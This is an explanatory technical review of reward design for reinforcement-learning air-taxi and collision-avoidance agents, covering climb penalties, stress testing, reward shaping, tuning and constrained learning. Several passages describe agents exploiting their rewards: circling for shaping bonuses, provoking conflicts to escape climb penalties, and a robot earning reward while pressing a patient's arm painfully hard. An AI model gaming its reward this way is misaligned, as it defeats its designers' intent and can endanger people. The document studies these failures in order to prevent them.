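Designers should also rank flights that involve risk. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Driving and parking have the same average score when the probability of a crash is one in six. Knox and colleagues call this probability an indifference point and recommend comparing it with the risk people would accept.

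For the New York air taxis, the agent is indifferent between giving one instruction to climb and accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of an NMAC. If one in ten NMACs ended in contact, the agent would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision to avoid one instruction. According to Katz and colleagues, airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The comparison is a little unfair because an air taxi might also carry a separate collision avoidance system. Still, a designer who does this calculation will probably think harder about the weights.

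### Training agents and comparing them

People can rank only the flights they think of, and the agent may find others, so the next step is to train several agents and see what they do. Training on one term at a time reveals gross errors, such as a reversed sign, while sweeping the weights shows where behaviour changes. Murthy and colleagues varied the balance between separation and noise in steps of 0.05, fine enough to locate the weight at which aircraft stopped descending to avoid traffic. Testing only one weight on either side of that threshold would have shown that behaviour changed, but not how close the chosen weight was to the threshold.

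The fault may also lie in the training. Murthy and colleagues tried three learning rates, which control the size of each update to the policy. Scores swung widely at the highest rate, and the agent learned much more slowly at the lowest. If an agent fails to climb only under some training settings or random seeds, reducing the climb penalty is unlikely to be the right fix.

Murthy and colleagues also tested a simple controller that gives each stream of traffic its turn at an intersection and makes the other aircraft wait. Its aircraft climbed 1.45 times each on average and never lost separation. An agent trained mainly on separation, with a small weight on noise and none on energy, averaged 10.63 climbs per aircraft and 4.30 losses of separation per scenario. The simple controller achieved its results partly by making aircraft hover for an average of 93 seconds, which the agent couldn't do.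 Even so, a low number of climbs doesn't necessarily mean danger.

Altitude histograms have a similar limitation. If aircraft spend half their time at 1,000 feet and half at 2,000, the histogram doesn't show whether they all climbed halfway through or half of them climbed at the start. It also doesn't show whether any of them climbed when another aircraft was approaching. Histograms and action frequencies can reveal a difference between two agents, but the designer has to look at individual encounters to explain it.

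### Mapping the chosen action

A policy map shows what an agent does in one kind of encounter. The designer varies two quantities, such as the other aircraft's height and distance, keeps everything else fixed, and colours each point on the plot by the action the agent chooses.

Inaction in an area of the map can be reasonable. Katz and colleagues show maps for a simplified collision avoidance system that can advise a climb, a descent or nothing. It does nothing when a collision is so close that no manoeuvre would prevent it. It also waits when the other aircraft is further away at nearly the same height, because it isn't yet clear which will end up above the other. To find the effect of a climb penalty, designers should map one agent trained with the penalty and one trained without it, and examine where the two maps differ.

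Less manoeuvring can be safer, even in dense traffic. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) added a learned correction to a precomputed policy that tells aircraft to turn. The paper's maps show that the correction generally shrank the area in which the system gave instructions. In the densest simulated traffic, the corrected system had about 17 near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 92 for the original system and 86 with no system at all. The original system ordered so many turns that routes became almost eight times as long as the direct path, and aircraft kept encountering more traffic.

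In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues studied drones that climb or descend through layers of airspace 25 feet deep. Their agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the target layer and −1 for an intrusion, which meant coming within 50 metres horizontally and 25 feet vertically of another drone. Manoeuvres carried no penalty. The researchers mapped the speeds the agents chose against how close another drone would pass and how soon.

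The map for an agent that controlled only vertical speed has a sharp edge at 50 metres. It changed its vertical speed according to whether it was in conflict, and took little account of how closely the other drone would pass. An agent that could also change its horizontal speed kept its vertical speed fairly steady and reduced it only as a last resort.

Two of the four agents climbed and descended slowly even when they had no conflict to avoid. This reduced the number of intrusions per minute, but each manoeuvre took longer, so the drones met more conflicts. Groot and colleagues think training had settled on a poor policy, and suggest a higher discount factor. These agents had no climb penalty, so a designer who saw the same slow climbs in an agent with one could be wrong to blame the penalty. Designers should also count intrusions per flight, because the rate per minute makes a slow agent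 look safer than it is.

### Encounters that only a climb can resolve

The most direct test for a side effect is an encounter in which the aircraft has to climb. In the Austin system, any conflict at 1,000 feet requires a climb. The designer puts another aircraft on a head-on course, leaves the level above empty and allows enough time for the climb. Without a climb, the two aircraft should always lose separation, so that a safe result can't be due to chance. Li and colleagues applied this principle in a three-aircraft encounter where an NMAC was certain unless the system intervened.

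The designer then repeats the encounter with only one variable changed. The number of previous climbs is a good choice because in this reward function it affects only the penalty. If the agent climbs when the count is zero but holds its level when the count is five, the rising penalty has changed its decision. The designer can also raise the count one climb at a time to see where the probability of climbing falls.

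The break-even rule predicts roughly when the agent should stop climbing. If the predicted limit is the sixth climb, as in the earlier example, but the agent stops after the second, the training is a more likely cause than the formula. The prediction can't be exact, because the agent can't predict exactly how long a neighbour will stay. Results are also less reliable for climb counts that rarely occurred in training.

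In this test, the other aircraft should keep to its course. When both aircraft use the same policy, each gains if the other climbs, and a neighbour that always moved would hide an agent's reluctance to move. Brittain and colleagues simulated traffic in which some aircraft had no separation system and followed their flight plans. When at least 95% of aircraft carried the new agent, the probability of an NMAC was 5% of the probability with no system. When 75% or fewer carried a system, an older agent did better than the new one. The researchers didn't test whether the penalties on manoeuvres contributed to this.

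### Which term decided the action

Reward decomposition separates the influence of the different terms on a single decision. It works because the reward is a sum. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For the Austin reward function,

Q(s, a) = ρₙQₙ(s, a) + ρₛQₛ(s, a) + ρₑQₑ(s, a)

where Qₙ, Qₛ and Qₑ are the expected totals for noise, separation and energy. All three have to assume that the agent follows the same policy after the first action. If each assumed the best policy for its own goal, they would describe three different flights and the sum would be wrong.

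The designer calculates each part for climbing and for holding, then subtracts one from the other. The table shows this calculation for the head-on encounter, with equal weights on separation and energy. The calculation assumes that the aircraft will climb twice more later in the flight, and it ignores discounting.

| Gain from climbing instead of holding | Third climb | Seventh climb |
|---|---|---|
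| Less crowding | +0.200 | +0.200 |
| Penalty for this climb | −0.075 | −0.175 |
| Higher penalties for two later climbs | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Total | +0.075 | −0.025 |

The third and seventh climbs improve separation equally. The climb penalty is the only reason the agent should make the third and refuse the seventh.

A designer can get these figures for a trained agent by training a separate network output for each term. The designer can also copy the simulation at the moment of decision, run it many times with a climb and many times with a hold, and add up each term separately. This takes more computing but doesn't rely on a network's estimates.

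Li and colleagues instead split the expected total by neighbouring aircraft. For each possible action, their original system takes the lowest score for any neighbour, then chooses the action whose lowest score is best. This identifies the aircraft that determined the decision, but each neighbour's score still mixes safety with the penalty for turning.

Decomposition explains a decision only under the current reward function. With a smaller climb penalty, the agent would learn a different policy, and all the expected totals would change.

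### Searching for rare failures

A dangerous refusal to climb might occur only in an unusual combination of circumstances that these tests don't include. Random simulation is a slow way to find it. Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate requires billions of simulated encounters.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a second learning agent to look for failures. This agent controls the random events in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors or the way other pilots fly. At each step it chooses an event, the simulator moves forward, and the system being tested responds. The searching agent's reward has three parts:

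- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose.
- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, it receives a bonus.
- If the encounter ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The distance penalty leads the search towards near misses until it finds a failure. The logarithms then steer it towards more likely failures, because adding the logarithms of several probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. Without the logarithms, the search could return far-fetched accidents, such as one in which a pilot swerves into another aircraft at the last moment.

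The search simulates each encounter thousands of times, more often trying choices that have led to high scores. It doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, because it controls events through the simulator's random-number seeds and can replay any flight by reusing them. This mattered for ACAS X because the researchers received it as a compiled program.

Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS X. These figures aren't accident rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to an NMAC and they then searched for the worst outcome. When they ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, they found no NMACs.

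In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. A pilot told to climb then started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the pilots received the same instruction and flew closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

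A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best results from each. In 28 of the 27,000 results, ACAS X had an NMAC and the older TCAS didn't. A search for the opposite case found 39 in which only TCAS had one.

Some of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft that were climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time in such encounters. Because ACAS X penalizes each alert, this is probably the closest real example of the side effect that a climb penalty might cause. Lee and colleagues treat it as a trade-off, and the overall figures support that view. In three large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of an NMAC by between 17% and 54% compared with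 TCAS.

Designers could use the same comparison on two air-taxi agents, one trained with a climb penalty and one without. They would search for the most likely encounters in which only the agent with the penalty has an NMAC. They would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs of agents, because two training runs can produce different policies even with the same reward function.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that an agent is safe. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the encounter and can get stuck on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one.

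### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but real systems have too many cases to check one by one. The main table in ACAS X divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, and a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion combinations.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore prove a more limited result. They define safe regions, the sets of positions and speeds from which a pilot following a given instruction can always avoid an NMAC. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can also manoeuvre, and prove that the first pilot has a safe response to every move. The proof requires a limit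 on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre.

These proofs show that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that a trained agent will choose it. They could still help designers find a side effect. If climbing would keep an aircraft inside a safe region and holding its altitude would take it outside, an agent that holds has given up a guaranteed escape. The aircraft might still pass safely, but a designer would want a very good reason for that choice.

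Other tools check the neural network itself. Katz and colleagues give the example of verifying that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. For the Austin agent, a designer might require climbing to be more likely than holding whenever a neighbour on the same level is within 500 metres and the level above is empty, whatever the climb count. Any exception would identify a situation in which the agent is too reluctant to climb.

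Choosing the requirement is difficult because the Austin agent can't distinguish an approaching neighbour from one flying away, so this rule would also require unnecessary climbs. The check also covers only one decision at a time, so an agent could pass it and still run into problems over a sequence of decisions.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators combine several kinds of evidence. The best available example is the approval of ACAS X, which Katz and colleagues describe in detail. Standards organisations in the United States and Europe first agreed on the performance the system had to achieve. The design team reported simulation results to their committees, and other organisations often independently evaluate such systems. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, then issue technical orders for manufacturers, who also need approval to install the equipment on each type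 of aircraft.

The developers spent 15 months alternately simulating the system and adjusting it. They flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, and airline pilots later used the system in ordinary operations for nine months. Despite the earlier simulation, those flights revealed problems with traffic alerts and with the tracking of other aircraft. The evaluation also covered unnecessary alerts and reversals, so a system that avoided collisions by constantly disturbing pilots would have done badly.

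A learned air-taxi controller would be harder to approve than ACAS X, which looks up its decisions in a table and has its logic published as computer code in the standard. A neural network has no such rules for an engineer to read. Katz and colleagues expect certifying these networks to require new procedures that also consider the wider system in which they operate.

Brittain and colleagues would want to use more realistic simulations, with weather and delayed responses, and to search for failures with methods such as adaptive stress testing. In the meantime, they suggest that an agent could recommend manoeuvres to human air traffic controllers. A controller might then notice when a climb was necessary and the agent hadn't suggested one, though the researchers say this would need its own trials.

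Analysts continue to look for faults in TCAS and ACAS X after approval, using reports that the systems broadcast automatically whenever they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre. A similar scheme for air taxis could easily miss an agent that climbed too rarely, because it would send no report when it gave no instruction. Operators would have to search the recorded positions of all aircraft for close encounters in which the agent did nothing.

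## Repairing the reward by reshaping and tuning it

When tests trace an agent's failure to climb to its training or its reward, the designer can change the reward function and train the agent again. If climbing would raise the agent's score but the agent hasn't learned this, extra rewards during training can guide it toward climbing. If climbing would lower the score, this guidance won't help, and the designer has to change the size of the climb penalty or the situations in which it applies.

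### Refunding the climb on the way down

Badly chosen extra rewards can create new loopholes, like the one that had a simulated bicycle riding in circles. Ng and colleagues found a form that avoids them, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. When the aircraft moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor.

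Suppose the potential falls by c for each altitude level, so that it is 0 at 1,000 feet, −c at 1,500 and −2c at 2,000. Without discounting (γ = 1), every climb costs c and every descent refunds c. A penalty on climbs alone gives no refund, so the totals differ:

| Flight | Penalty on climbs alone | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Up, down | −c | 0 |
| Up, down, up | −2c | −c |
| Up, down, up, down | −2c | 0 |

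The same cancellation happens on any flight. Over n steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because the aircraft is in that state before the agent acts. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping changes the total for every flight from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and near-best policies stay near-best.

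This still holds with discounting, although the aircraft recovers the penalty over several steps. With γ = 0.99, an aircraft that climbs from the bottom level loses 0.99c, then gains 0.01c for each step it stays there and c when it descends. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero.

This guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't represent real energy use. A designer who replaced the climb penalty with the shaping term above would get the same best policy as with no penalty. The term adds back on descent all that it subtracted on the climb, which would suit an aircraft that recovered all the energy of a climb on the way down. A real aircraft loses some of that energy, and an energy penalty should measure the loss.

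### When the refund never arrives

The potential has to be zero at the end of every training episode, or shaping can change which ending the agent prefers. Grześ (2017) gives an example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and one with a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. At any discount factor above about 0.1, shaping makes the ending with no reward score higher.

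Aircraft training can run into this problem when episodes stop while aircraft are still cruising. With c at 0.05, an aircraft at 3,000 feet when a 20-step episode ends has yet to receive a refund of about 0.16 after discounting. An aircraft at 1,000 feet has no refund left to receive, so the shaping favours low flying after all. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't fix this, because differences in potential one step earlier have the same effect. Grześ solves the problem by setting the final state's potential to zero, so that the aircraft receives the refund as the episode ends.

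His result also gives another way to understand the Austin air-taxi penalty. That agent's state includes the number of climbs so far, k, so one can define a potential of −0.025k(k + 1). Ignoring discounting, the change in this potential with each climb is exactly the rising penalty of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on. The penalty can change the best policy because the count never falls and the program never adds the total back when the aircraft lands.

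With many aircraft, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Grześ explains that shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, again provided the final potential is zero. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. Preserving the equilibria doesn't determine which one the aircraft will learn.

### Guiding an agent towards useful climbs

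Shaping is most useful when the reward function is sound but the rewards arrive late. In experiments, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate of the remaining distance to a goal as the potential, and they report that learning time fell substantially. An air-taxi designer could use a potential that falls as the expected crowding on an aircraft's level rises. Leaving a crowded level would then bring an immediate reward, which might help an agent that rarely tries climbing to learn the value of doing so.

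Shaping wouldn't have solved the problem for the agent that Badea and colleagues penalized for every step it spent on a second altitude level. It might have led the agent to try that level more often, but the large penalty would still have made long stays there a poor choice.

The standard guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Grześ notes that the potential can be allowed to change under fairly mild conditions. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists the relationship between the speed of such changes and learning stability as unresolved, so a fixed potential is the safer choice for a first repair.

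### Waiving the penalty in a conflict

A designer who wants to discourage routine climbs but not emergency ones could waive the penalty when the program predicts a conflict. The program could do this as TCAS does, by extending both aircraft's current paths and checking how soon and how closely they will pass. The agent's state would have to include the prediction, or the agent couldn't tell which climbs were penalized.

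In the earlier head-on example, with weights of 0.05 on separation and 0.95 on energy, climbing saved 0.020 in crowding but incurred a penalty of 0.048. With the waiver, climbing scores 0.020 better than holding. The program should also leave waived climbs out of the climb count, because otherwise each one would raise the penalty for every later climb.

The warning has to come early enough for the aircraft to finish its climb before the conflict. An Austin air taxi takes half a minute to climb one level, so an agent that waited for a penalty waiver 20 seconds before the conflict would start too late. A longer prediction window gives the agent more time, but it also produces more false alarms and therefore more unpenalized climbs.

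An agent might also learn to seek out conflicts. Suppose an aircraft is following another at a steady distance, so the program predicts no conflict and penalises a climb away from the crowding. If the agent can change speed, it could accelerate towards the aircraft ahead until the program predicted a conflict, and then climb without a penalty. With equal weights on separation and energy, the penalty is normally 0.125 for a fifth climb and 0.05 for each step beside a close neighbour. The agent could therefore spend two steps dangerously close and lose only 0.10, less than the penalty for the climb. The Austin agent can't change speed, but it could delay a climb until another aircraft approached.

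The designer can remove this incentive by penalizing entry into a predicted conflict by at least as much as the penalty the agent avoids on the climb. The program must not reverse the entry penalty when the conflict ends, because the penalty would then be potential-based and would leave the loophole open. Some aircraft would be penalized for conflicts that others caused, but a penalty that an agent can't avoid doesn't change which action is best for it.

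ACAS X already applies some costs only in particular situations. According to Katz and colleagues, it adds them when it looks up its options during flight, for example to discourage instructions to descend at low altitude. It also adds large costs to instructions that would clash with the other aircraft's manoeuvre. Because the developers calculate the main table without these costs, its policy can't exploit them, but it also can't account for them. An early instruction might therefore depend on a later descent that the added cost then rules out.

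### Small costs against a large one

The main ACAS X table has a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. To penalize a strengthening or a reversal, the program needs a record of its previous instruction. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) therefore lists the previous instruction among the seven variables that describe an encounter in the turning table for drones.

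The developers calculate the scores by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. At each earlier moment, it compares the expected total penalty from acting now with that from waiting.

In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1, and an early instruction, which is certain to prevent it, carries a penalty of 0.01. If the system waits, the danger may pass by itself. If the danger persists, the system must give a stronger instruction that carries a penalty of 0.02 and leaves a 1% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 0.03. Waiting is better if the probability that the danger will persist is below one in three. If the designer halves the penalties for both instructions, this threshold falls to one in four, so the system acts on weaker evidence.

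A climb penalty could work in the same way if paired with a separate, large penalty for losing separation. The Austin reward function has no separation penalty, so lowering its climb penalty would encourage climbs away from harmless traffic as well as dangerous traffic. A designer who cares about conflicts should probably add a separation penalty before adjusting the weights.

### Tuning three costs by computer

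Choosing the small penalties by hand is slow because each change requires new training and testing. Cone and colleagues automated much of the search for their drone collision avoidance agent. They fixed the penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 1 and varied the penalties for alerting, reversing and ceasing an alert between 0 and 1.

The researchers used a surrogate optimizer, a program that builds a cheap approximation of how the results depend on the settings. After testing an initial spread of settings, it repeatedly chooses the setting with the largest expected improvement. The researchers tried 147 settings and trained three agents on each, because agents with identical rewards can learn different behaviour. Training took six hours per setting. Each agent then flew 50,000 simulated encounters, half of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without any action.

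To rank the agents, the researchers compared their rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals with those of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. For each rate, they calculated

S = (R² − 1)/2

where R is the agent's rate divided by the ACAS Xu rate. Matching ACAS Xu gives 0, and the squared term makes a large shortfall in one measure hard to offset with good results in another. The final score, which the optimizer tried to minimise, gave a weight of 0.80 to alerts, 0.15 to reversals and only 0.05 to NMACs.

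Those weights look strange for a safety system, because alerting twice as often as ACAS Xu adds 1.2 to the score, while having six times as many NMACs adds less than 0.9. The researchers chose them because many agents avoided NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter. They kept adjusting the weights as results came in, so they still relied on trial and error, but now to design the score they used to judge the rewards.

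The chosen setting cut the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.0007 per step. Including the penalty for ceasing, a ten-step alert now costs 0.02 instead of 0.15. It is therefore worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than two percentage points, compared with 15 before. The final test shows the effect:

| Probability of | Untuned agent | Tuned agent | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 0.0062 | 0.0024 | 0.00098 |
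| Alert | 16.0% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Reversal | 1.87% | 0.47% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut NMACs by 61%, in exchange for more alerts. ACAS Xu still did better on all three measures.

Predicting conflicts improved the agent's safety about as much as tuning did. To save computing time during the search, the researchers had switched off the feature that predicts conflicts and lets the agent act earlier. With it off, tuning cut the NMAC probability from 0.0134 to 0.0061. Switching it back on cut the untuned agent's probability to 0.0062. A designer whose agent climbs too late should therefore check the information it receives as well as its penalties.

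The final test also reused the encounters from the search. The search made 147 attempts, so some of the improvement could come from settings that happened to suit those encounters. The full collection contained ten million encounters, so the final test could have used fresh ones, and stress tests could have looked for rarer failures.

### One reward, three different agents

Some settings produced very different agents from the same reward function. The table shows four of the five best settings:

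| Setting | Alert penalty per step | Reversal penalty | Ceasing penalty | Alert rates of the three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 (chosen) | 0.00070 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 27%, 22%, 19% |
| 52 | 0.000014 | 0.625 | 0.102 | 19%, 92%, 32% |
| 124 | 0.000097 | 0.655 | 0.103 | 42%, 100%, 100% |
| 139 | 0.00072 | 0.085 | 0.014 | 17%, 19%, 18% |

In setting 52, the penalty for ending an alert equals the total penalty for continuing it for about 7,500 steps, so an agent that has started an alert has almost no reason to stop. This may explain the split, since small differences early in training could lead one agent to alert rarely and another to alert nearly all the time.

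Cone and colleagues ranked each setting by the best of its three agents, which put settings 52 and 124 in the top five, but they then rejected both as unstable. The scattered results in unstable regions also misled the optimizer into exploring further, so the researchers sometimes overrode it and picked settings by hand.

The spread between agents matters as much as the best result when a designer is repairing a climb penalty. If one agent climbs out of conflicts and two others trained with the same reward hold their level, the designer can't rely on the next training run to produce a good agent. In setting 52, a designer who had trained only the first agent would have seen an alert rate almost identical to that of ACAS Xu. Even three agents are too few to measure the spread well.

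### Adding terms after watching the agent fly

Many designers start with a simple reward and add a term whenever they see the agent do something they don't like. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for an agent that returns a jet trainer to level flight from dangerous positions, such as a steep climb with the wings far from level.

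The researchers' first reward depended only on how far the aircraft was from level flight. The agent learned to recover, but its control movements oscillated, so the researchers added a penalty for rapid control changes, which made the movements smoother. When they set the penalty's weight too high, the agent stopped acting at all, which an excessive climb penalty can also cause.

They next tried making the reward for correcting one angle depend on the other, but training failed to produce an acceptable policy. They also noticed that the agents often exposed the pilot to negative g, the force that pushes a pilot up against the straps, so they ended the episode whenever the g-force went below −2g. In a nose-high position, the new agent learned to bring the nose down while flying upside down and then roll upright, which largely avoided negative g.

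Ending an episode works as a penalty here because nearly every step earns a positive reward, so the agent loses the remaining rewards if it stops early. In the Austin system, the rewards are zero or negative, so ending an episode after a loss of separation could encourage the agent to lose separation.

Experts from the manufacturer preferred the agent to a conventional controller, mainly because it recovered faster. In one of the two published cases, the agent levelled the wings in about six seconds, while the controller took eight. But the researchers don't report how agents trained on the same reward compared with each other, so it is hard to tell how much each new term contributed.

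### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Repeated adjustment can produce a reward function that works only with the training method the designer used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simple game in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry.

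The researchers tried 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well agents did on the real goal during training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions, the rankings from most pairs of learning algorithms were also nearly unrelated.

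These scores cover all of training, so an agent can score low because it learned slowly, even if its final policy is good. The game is also far simpler than air traffic. Still, the result is a good reason not to copy Cone and colleagues' penalties into a system with a different algorithm, and to check the agent again if designers change the discount factor after tuning a climb penalty.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the game. Of the 22 whose results allowed a test, 15 had submitted a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much worse than another reward they had tried. Of all 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Many of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together, much as a climb penalty might work in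 light traffic and fail in heavy traffic.

The main cause was that participants judged each situation separately and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards. One participant rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, so its best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Calculating the break-even point for a climb avoids this mistake because it compares total rewards. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also avoids it by comparing whole flights, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that it can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect their actual beliefs.

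Trial and error is nevertheless the normal method. Researchers told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the rewards this way in all eight of the self-driving car papers they were asked about. Only one of the ten papers that Knox's team studied most closely fully specified the reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Without those details, another team can't tell whether a reward failed because it was bad or because the training differed.

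### Letting a language model revise the reward

Language models can now do much of this work. They write a reward function as code, train an agent, examine the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and tests 30 variations in their design. Only four variations clearly helped, including summarizing the feedback for the model and keeping the best version of an agent from any point in its training. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because the models mostly adjusted weights instead of changing the structure of the reward.

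Automation makes it easier to test more rewards, but the designer still needs a reliable measure of success. In one task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In two other tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers rated the agents' movements and judged all nine unnatural.

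To test whether training caused the problem, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These earned similar rewards, which showed that the problem was in the benchmark's formula. An aircraft designer could run the same test before starting an automated search. A scripted aircraft that never climbs, even when another is approaching head-on, should score badly. If it scores well, the search may well produce an agent that behaves the same way.

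## Putting separation first with constraints and priorities

Murthy and colleagues rank separation above noise and energy, but their reward function can express that ranking only through weights. However large the weight on separation, a large enough reduction in climbs will outweigh a loss of separation. Designers who want to avoid this trade-off can instead set the number of losses of separation they will accept and let the training program find the weight that meets that limit.

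### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to do as well as possible on one quantity while keeping another within a stated limit. For an air taxi, the problem might be to

minimise M(π) subject to L(π) ≤ d

where M(π) is the average number of climbs per episode under policy π, L(π) is the average number of losses of separation, and d is the limit.

Most methods turn this into a single formula, the Lagrangian:

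M(π) + λ(L(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (the Greek letter lambda) is a number that can't go below zero. While λ stays fixed, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum in which each climb adds 1 and each loss of separation adds λ. The limit has no effect on the best policy at that point, because λd is the same for every policy. It matters because the program keeps adjusting λ during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(L(π) − d))

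where α is a step size. Too many losses raise the multiplier. When losses fall below the limit, the multiplier falls too, and the agent can save more climbs.

Suppose the limit is one loss per episode, α is 0.5 and λ starts at 2. The current policy averages three losses, so λ becomes 2 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 3. The agent now benefits from making up to three extra climbs to prevent one loss, up from two. After more training, the average falls to 0.4 losses, and λ becomes 3 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 2.7.

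The standard version discounts the constraint as well as the reward, so a limit can allow more losses of separation than its value suggests. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of separation 100 steps into an episode counts as only 0.37 of a loss, so a limit of 1 would allow an average of 2.7 losses that late in the episode. Designers who want to limit the actual number of losses should leave the constraint undiscounted.

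### A policy that no weight selects

A limit can also select policies that a weighted sum would never select, whatever the weight. In this invented example, a designer compares three policies by adding each one's climbs to a weight times its losses of separation, then chooses the policy with the lowest total.

| Policy | Climbs | Losses | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 1.25 | Total at weight 2 |
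|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Climb sometimes | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.125 | 8 |
| Climb readily | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Climb sometimes" beats "Stay low" only at weights above 2, and beats "Climb readily" only at weights below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so even a very fine sweep of weights would miss it. But neither of the other policies is better on both measures, and if the designer allows 2.5 losses and must choose one of the three, "Climb sometimes" is the right choice.

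The answer changes if the operator can mix policies. Picking a policy at random each morning, with a 62.5% chance of "Stay low" and a 37.5% chance of "Climb readily", also averages 2.5 losses, but with 1.875 climbs instead of 3. On averages alone, then, there is no reason to choose "Climb sometimes", and excluding it with the weighted sum was correct.

Each day has either four losses of separation or none. Averaging across days may be fine for energy, where high-use and low-use days offset each other. It is much harder to defend for separation, and it would be unacceptable if no day may have more than three losses. In that case, the designer needs a limit that each policy meets on its own.

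The multiplier λ never settles in this example. When λ is below 1.25, the agent learns "Stay low", which exceeds the limit by 1.5 losses and so raises λ. When λ is above 1.25, it learns "Climb readily", which is 2.5 losses under the limit and so lowers λ. Over a long run, training alternates between the two policies in the same proportions as the mixture, so the average meets the limit. But the policy the designer saves at the end will be one or the other.

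### When multipliers are enough

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that multipliers can in principle solve the constrained problem exactly. If rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with some margin, the best value achievable under the limits equals the value found by solving the problem through its multipliers.

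The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, a third can choose its actions at random in proportions that put all its expected totals on a straight line between theirs. The curve of best possible trade-offs therefore has no dents where a weighted sum would miss policies. The weighted sum missed "climb sometimes" only because the list had three policies and no mixtures of them.

A neural network can't represent every policy, so a gap may remain. Paternain and colleagues show that its size is at most proportional to

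ε/(1 − γ)

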